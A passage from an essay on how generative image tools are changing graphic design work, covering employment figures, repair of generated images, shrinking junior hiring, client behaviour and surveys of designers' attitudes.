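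Official figures for other countries can cause a similar confusion. A Statistics Canada (2026) study suggests that jobs in some cultural industries are more exposed to generative AI. The agency's scores measure how far AI could replace, assist or change an occupation's tasks, not how many jobs have been lost or gained.

### Interest rates, advertising and print

The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5 per cent by the summer of 2023, and the best-known image generators opened to the public while rates were rising. When borrowing is expensive, a company may postpone a new product, which also delays its packaging, launch advertisements and website. But employment grew in interior and industrial design, whose clients also borrow. This suggests that interest rates were not the main reason graphic design employment fell in the latest count, though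 they could have held back hiring earlier.

Companies have moved advertising spending from television, radio and print to social media, and a 2026 annual report from Otis College links this to a move away from polished, studio-made advertisements. A brand that used to commission one campaign from an agency may now want fifty quick posts from its own staff. Large agencies have also merged. These changes reduce work for designers even if nobody at the brand uses a generator, but they also favour cheap, good-enough pictures, which generators supply, so the changes in advertising and the use of generators reinforce each other.

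The decline of print was probably only part of the reason graphic design employment fell between 2024 and 2025. In 2023, printing firms and the publishers of newspapers, magazines, books and directories employed 27,520 graphic designers, about one in eight of the total. To account for the whole fall, they would have had to dismiss about 60 per cent of their designers in a year.

### How entry jobs can shrink while the total holds

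The Bureau projected about 20,000 openings a year for graphic designers in the United States from 2024 to 2034, but expected the occupation to add only 560 jobs a year. The other 97 per cent of openings would come from replacing people who leave. Beginners therefore depend much more on what employers do when a designer leaves than on whether the profession is growing.

The national count of designers could barely change for years even if many studios stopped hiring graduates. For example, a studio with twelve designers might lose two each year and replace them with graduates, whom it trains on background removal, resizing and simple layouts. Once software does much of that work, the studio might instead hire a designer laid off by a magazine and an experienced freelancer who wants a salary. It would still report twelve designers to the government.

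The employer survey can't show this, because it records occupation and pay but not how long a person has been in the trade. There is a hint of it in the latest projections, which put openings for graphic designers at 16,000 a year, a fifth fewer than in the previous round, although the occupation is projected to shrink by only 1.7 per cent in ten years. These openings are places for people entering the occupation, who need not be graduates.

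Any shortage of beginners would take years to affect the supply of art directors. According to Adobe, graphic designers typically start with a year's experience or less, and art directors with more than five. Most of the 53,070 art directors on payrolls in May 2025 got their first jobs before image generators existed. If employers stopped hiring juniors in 2024, the number of people qualified to direct would not start to fall until about 2030.

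## What designers and their clients report about working with generated images

A designer's work can change completely while their title and salary stay the same, so counts of jobs and pay can't show the change. This happened to the anonymous writer of a letter to the advice column of the online magazine Creative Boom. Most of the writer's jobs now began with something generated and nearly finished, and the task was to tidy the type and fix the spacing. "The money's fine, mostly," the writer added, but the job now felt like running "a correction service".

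### Repairing generated work

Bad amateur pictures create paid work most directly when someone has to repair them, as printers found when customers' home-made files would not print. Demand for repairs seems to be growing. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, cites a *Guardian* report that job listings for cleaning up AI output had risen by 87 per cent. The figure covers all AI output, so it doesn't show how many of the jobs involved pictures. Freelancers complained that clients offered too little for the work.

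*Creative Industries and GenAI* (2025), a policy brief from the Institute for the Future of Work, also finds that repair work pays badly. It warns that cheap generated work pushes creative workers into "lower-paid tasks like fine-tuning or post-production", but gives no figures for this. The brief comes from a publicly funded two-year project with Queen Mary University of London and the Alan Turing Institute. The project's partners were four unions for performers, musicians, authors, and backstage and broadcasting staff. These unions have an interest in showing harm and do not mainly represent graphic designers.

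Nobody quoted in the column names a fee, so we can't directly compare these fees with those for original work. The letter writer and the freelancers may both be right about the money, because a designer on a salary or a day rate earns the same whatever the task, while a freelancer who charges by the job faces a client who thinks it is nearly done. If the manager of the ninety-seat theatre believes that a generated poster is nine-tenths finished, £30 may seem a fair offer for the last tenth, even though the freelancer may have to rebuild the whole layout because the lettering is part of the picture.

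The volume of repair work matters as much as the rate. In the earlier made-up case, where customers make 80 per cent of the pictures themselves, professionals keep their hours only if every eight amateur pictures bring them as much work as three commissions. If a commission takes five hours, that is 15 hours, and an hour's tidying on each of the eight pictures would supply only eight.

Repair work also gives the professional less say over the picture. In the letter writer's jobs, someone else has already settled the subject, the mood and much of the composition. The professional corrects the result, which is part of an art director's work, but doesn't decide what the picture is for. For a designer who used to come up with the ideas, this is lower-grade work, whatever it pays. Ilai Briones, a brand and web designer, put up with it for months before giving notice, because it was taking away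 "the creative thinking". Another designer, Andrew Montgomery, thinks the profession should refuse such jobs. He said people don't take a burnt tray of food to a restaurant and ask the chef to fix it, and asked why designers tolerate the same treatment. Refusing is easier for designers who have other clients.

### Learning to judge without the routine work

*AI & Creativity Report 2026*, published by D&AD, a non-profit that runs design and advertising awards, looked at the effect on beginners. D&AD's researchers spoke to 197 founders, creative directors, lecturers and other leaders in 30 countries, and analysed more than 10,000 award entries. The conversations took 82 hours in total, or about 25 minutes each on average, according to Creative Boom's *D&AD has a stark message for creatives* (2026). Shutterstock Studios, part of a company that sells stock images, sponsored the work.

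Its central claim about training is that juniors acquired their instincts by doing layouts, first drafts, mock-ups and repeated revisions: "The repetition was the curriculum." Suppose a junior has to adapt the theatre's poster for a phone screen. The axe becomes a smudge at that size, so the junior crops in on it. A senior designer points out that the crop loses the joke, because nobody can see that the axe is standing among umbrellas. After fifty jobs like this, the junior sees the problem before making the crop. Software that produces an acceptable phone version straight away saves an afternoon, but the junior doesn't get to make the mistake and have it explained.

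Agencies do employ proportionally fewer young people. The Institute of Practitioners in Advertising, the trade body for British agencies, found that the share of its members' staff aged 25 and under fell from 17.4 to 11.8 per cent in three years. In the United States, people aged 20 to 24 held 10.5 per cent of advertising and public relations jobs in 2019 and 6.5 per cent in 2024. Creative Bloq's *Are junior creative roles really disappearing?* adds that the share of British agencies that had employed a graduate trainee in the previous year dropped from 56 to 43.4 per cent. It also mentions an analysis of 100 job listings that found 13 per cent were entry-level, but without an earlier count that figure doesn't show a decline. All the trends concern advertising agencies, where many staff never design anything.

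The cause is less certain. The American comparison starts three years before the public had image generators. D&AD also blames mergers and cost-cutting, and only 8 per cent of British agencies attribute their staff cuts directly to AI. Tyler Berry, co-founder of the design agency YeahNice, told Creative Bloq that the problem was "more about the industry and the economy right now". Jeff Bowerman, executive creative director at the agency Dept, has slowed junior hiring because projects move faster and juniors take "time and energy to train".

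Bowerman's reason may have more to do with AI than it seems, since juniors used to pay for much of their own training by doing routine work. In a made-up example, a graduate costs a studio £28,000 a year, uses £6,000 worth of a senior designer's time and produces £24,000 worth of resizing, cutting out and simple layouts, so the studio spends £10,000 a year on training. If software halves the value of the routine work, the studio spends £22,000, and the graduate may still leave for a competitor as soon as the training pays off. A studio that stopped hiring juniors for this reason could truthfully tell a survey that AI had not replaced anyone.

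Some routes into creative jobs remain. About 350 people apply for internships at Dept, which has 25 paid interns and usually creates an internship only when it could later offer a junior job. Issie Mandry, now an associate creative director at MSQ Sport + Entertainment, joined an agency as a producer and then asked for a creative role. She says this path still exists for people prepared to campaign for it. It's Nice That, a design magazine, worries that only "the most connected, audacious or obsessed" will find a way in, and those qualities have little to do with visual judgment.

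D&AD proposes redesigning junior jobs around critique and cultural awareness. A junior might spend the day explaining why eleven generated posters fail and the twelfth works, instead of making one. Emily Rickard, chief executive of the design company Buck, already looks for generalists rather than people with a single craft. But D&AD's chief executive, David Patton, said beginners now see competent work everywhere and have trouble learning what excellent work is. Bad work used to look lazy, he said in remarks quoted by Creative Bloq's *Replacing creative jobs with AI could have a hidden cost*, and now it looks competent and polished.

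*Expert Eyes, Machine Hands* closely examines what experienced judgement consists of. Five people who both practise and teach visual communication each tried to create a name, logo, can and bus-shelter poster for a fictional energy drink, using mainly DALL-E and ChatGPT-5. They recorded their screens, thought aloud, and reviewed the results together. The participants were also the researchers, and they teach the skills whose value was in question, so they had a reason to find those skills necessary.

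Participants found the software most useful at the start, when it helped them begin and discard weak directions early. One learned to hold back part of the brief because, when ChatGPT had all of it, "it just jumps the gun". They complained about the later work of refining a design. Warning labels became garbled, a carefully chosen red changed, and the lettering was so crude that one participant designed it by hand. Another thought that everything looked as if it had come from Canva, a popular program for making designs from templates.

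The 2026 generators have fixed much of the trouble with lettering and small changes. The complaint about a template look will last longer, because it is about the look the software produces when the user doesn't specify one. The lettering episode also bears on D&AD's remedy. The participant could see that the logos were too fat and could draw a thinner one, and he had probably learned both skills through the same practice. A junior trained only in critique might learn to see the fault without being able to fix it. That may be enough for an art director with a good generator, but nobody knows yet whether people can learn to see such faults without years of making things.

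### What clients do with their own pictures

Expert judges seem to mark generated work down. Entrants declared some use of AI in 27.6 per cent of D&AD's 2026 award entries. Of these entries, 56.2 per cent used generative AI, but only 44.7 per cent of the winners that declared AI did. Entries with generative AI therefore won a little over three-fifths as often as entries that declared only other kinds. Smaller budgets might explain some of the gap. The third premise of the hopeful argument, however, is about clients, and few of them judge images as expertly as an awards jury.

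The fullest account of clients' behaviour comes from artists. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), Jiang, Taylor and Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 378 professional visual artists, including illustrators, graphic designers and tattooists, between October 2025 and January 2026. Jiang is also an illustrator. The researchers recruited most respondents on social media and checked portfolios or similar evidence that they were professionals. More than half of the respondents lived in the United States. The researchers presented the survey as a study of AI's effects at work, which they acknowledge may have attracted people with strong complaints. Ninety-nine per cent of respondents disliked generative AI, so the percentages are a poor guide to artists in general, but the individual cases are informative.

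Some clients arrive with a generated picture as a brief. One 3D artist who avoids image generators had received clients' generated images "that I had to springboard off". This can help both sides, since a theatre manager who can't describe the right kind of comedy may be able to show the designer a picture of it. Hayley Gilmore, an art director quoted by Creative Boom, encourages clients who want to use AI to use it only for exploring visual directions they can't put into words. But clients can become attached to the example. A freelancer who receives a finished-looking poster covered in cherry blossom has to argue against a picture, which is harder than filling a gap in a written brief. Clients may also expect the job to go faster. A third of Jiang and colleagues' respondents reported shorter expected turnaround times, although 65 per cent had seen no change.

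Other clients don't hire anyone. Tulsa Flyer (2026) interviewed Carbonell, an artist and musician in Oklahoma who had watched local businesses, politicians and even some creative venues advertise with generated flyers. He hated seeing paid work disappear, but also saw a chance for designers to stand out. In the artists' survey, one respondent who had worked as an art director and concept artist reported losing a job: "They fired me, so it has been a very hard pill to swallow." One dismissal doesn't outweigh the national figures, in which art directors have held up better than graphic designers, but art directors evidently can lose work too.

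The hopeful argument depends on clients returning to designers after a poor result, and the evidence for this is thin. Vicky Tomlinson, co-founder of Kind & Wild Branding Studio, describes her approach: "Let them have a crack, and then show them something better!" That answers the objection that a manager who can't see that a poster is weak won't hire anyone to replace it, because the difference is easier to recognise when the two are side by side. But it works only on clients who are already talking to a studio. An illustrator and printmaker in Jiang and colleagues' survey reported that the spread of generated art "just brought me more customers", people who cared about handmade things. Those customers wanted work made by a person, and may never have made a bad picture themselves.

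Public ridicule could push more clients back to designers. 404 Media, a technology news site, found near-identical ChatGPT flyers advertising World Cup parties in France, junk removal in South Carolina and fundraisers in Texas. One viral parody, posted by Jill Oliver, read "if this is your flyer, I'm not going". The third premise depends on this kind of noticing, which here comes from audiences as well as designers. It may not lead to commissions, however. Oliver made the parody with ChatGPT, and an embarrassed organiser can use the same program to make a flyer in a different style. Most of the people discussing the flyers also already cared about design. A comic artist in the survey complained of "a segment of the population who seem to not care". Some designers have responded by trying to repair the flyers, according to Creative Bloq's *Graphic designers are trying to fix people's terrible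 AI flyers*.

Some clients refuse generated work. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, roughly a third of respondents said their clients or superiors discouraged AI, a third said they encouraged it, and a third reported neither. Discouragement came mostly from freelancers' clients, who worried about copyright, quality and their reputation, while encouragement came more often from employers who wanted faster work. One illustrator found publishers strict and advertisers much less so. Designers can make a living from strict clients, but a client who fears a lawsuit is paying more for the picture's origin than for the designer's judgement.

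Andy Strong, a digital and brand designer, expects clients to come back when AI companies stop subsidising their products and charge the full cost of each picture. The higher price seems unlikely to make much difference to a small client. One of the generators that Hartmann and colleagues tested cost $0.04 a picture, and at a hundred times that price it would still be far cheaper than a freelancer.

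Clients who stay with professionals may pay less without asking for a discount. D&AD reports that 70 per cent of agencies have not changed what they charge although AI has made the work faster, and concludes that clients have received the benefit. This follows only if agencies charge for their time. A freelancer who bills £30 an hour and now needs five hours instead of ten charges the theatre half as much, while one with a fixed price of £300 keeps the benefit, at least until the client realises how little time the poster takes. D&AD says the most successful agencies now charge for the decision and the rights to the work instead of for delivery, which would suit art directors but would be harder for a designer whom clients hire mainly to tidy type.

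### Who finds the work more interesting

Surveys of creative workers contradict each other because they reach different people. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) questioned designers as part of a test of AI tools. In that survey, 66 per cent reported higher earnings with AI and 80 per cent expected it to enhance creativity. A brand designer called it "a kind of creative partner" that gave quick visual form to an idea. Jiang and colleagues' survey spread through networks of people opposed to AI. Among the artists it reached, 85 per cent never used generative AI in their work, and 54 per cent thought it had reduced their income.

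The survey by Envato, which sells templates and other materials to creative workers, is useful because its result runs against the company's interest. May (2026), in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, reports that 58 per cent of the 1,033 respondents used AI every day, but only one in four had gained financially. More than half did not tell their clients they used it. If this is common, some clients who say they want human work are already paying for generated work, and clients don't know how fast a designer works until they figure it out themselves.

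Creative workers can use AI heavily without being enthusiastic about it. DIGIT Lab (2026), a research centre for digital innovation at the University of Exeter, commissioned a survey of British creative workers. In it, 94 per cent used AI somewhere in their process and 42 per cent used it daily, but only 11 per cent considered machine-made work creatively valid. Among the designers, 81 per cent said that AI dulls creativity.

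Designers who enjoy the change tend to say they get to the interesting part sooner. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Mehedi Hasan Limon, who runs a digital marketing agency in Bangladesh, said work took much less time than before. Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* concludes from creative workers' accounts of their tasks that AI has made first drafts much easier and that judgement is "filling the space". Adobe sells the tools, but the lecturers with the energy drink, who were willing to call their results "garbage", also found the early stages liberating.

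The letter writer uses the same kind of software, or at least its output, and finds the work duller. Limon and the lecturers use a generator to try out their own ideas, whereas the letter writer receives the result of somebody else's. Eilidh McDonald, a graphic designer and art director, worries that "if we're all AI creative directors now", even designers who start with their own ideas will miss the accidental discoveries they make while trying to make something else. She is describing a loss in the quality of ideas, which would take years to show up in pay and employment figures.

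More choice can also make directing harder. *Decision paralysis, lost conviction and no juniors* (Cowan, 2026) describes a report by the company MikeTeevee on creative leaders at some of the world's biggest brands. The leaders recognised all three problems in their own teams, and Cowan writes that these were developing long before the tools arrived. Fifty generated versions of a campaign help a team that knows what it wants, but give an unsure team more to argue about. This is a good reason for such companies to keep experienced art directors, but not a reason to hire anyone new.

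Seniority also seems to affect how people feel about AI. A June survey by Adobe (2026) found that most creative workers were undecided about it, that mid-career professionals were among the most enthusiastic, and that the youngest were the least excited. Adobe suggests that confidence and stability matter more than age. People who learned to judge pictures before image generators arrived can now use that judgement faster, while beginners face the same tools without it. For another of its reports, D&AD surveyed 3,444 students and graduates, and 43 per cent said that the role they had trained for only partly exists, according to *D&AD: creative jobs change faster than students can train* (May, 2026).
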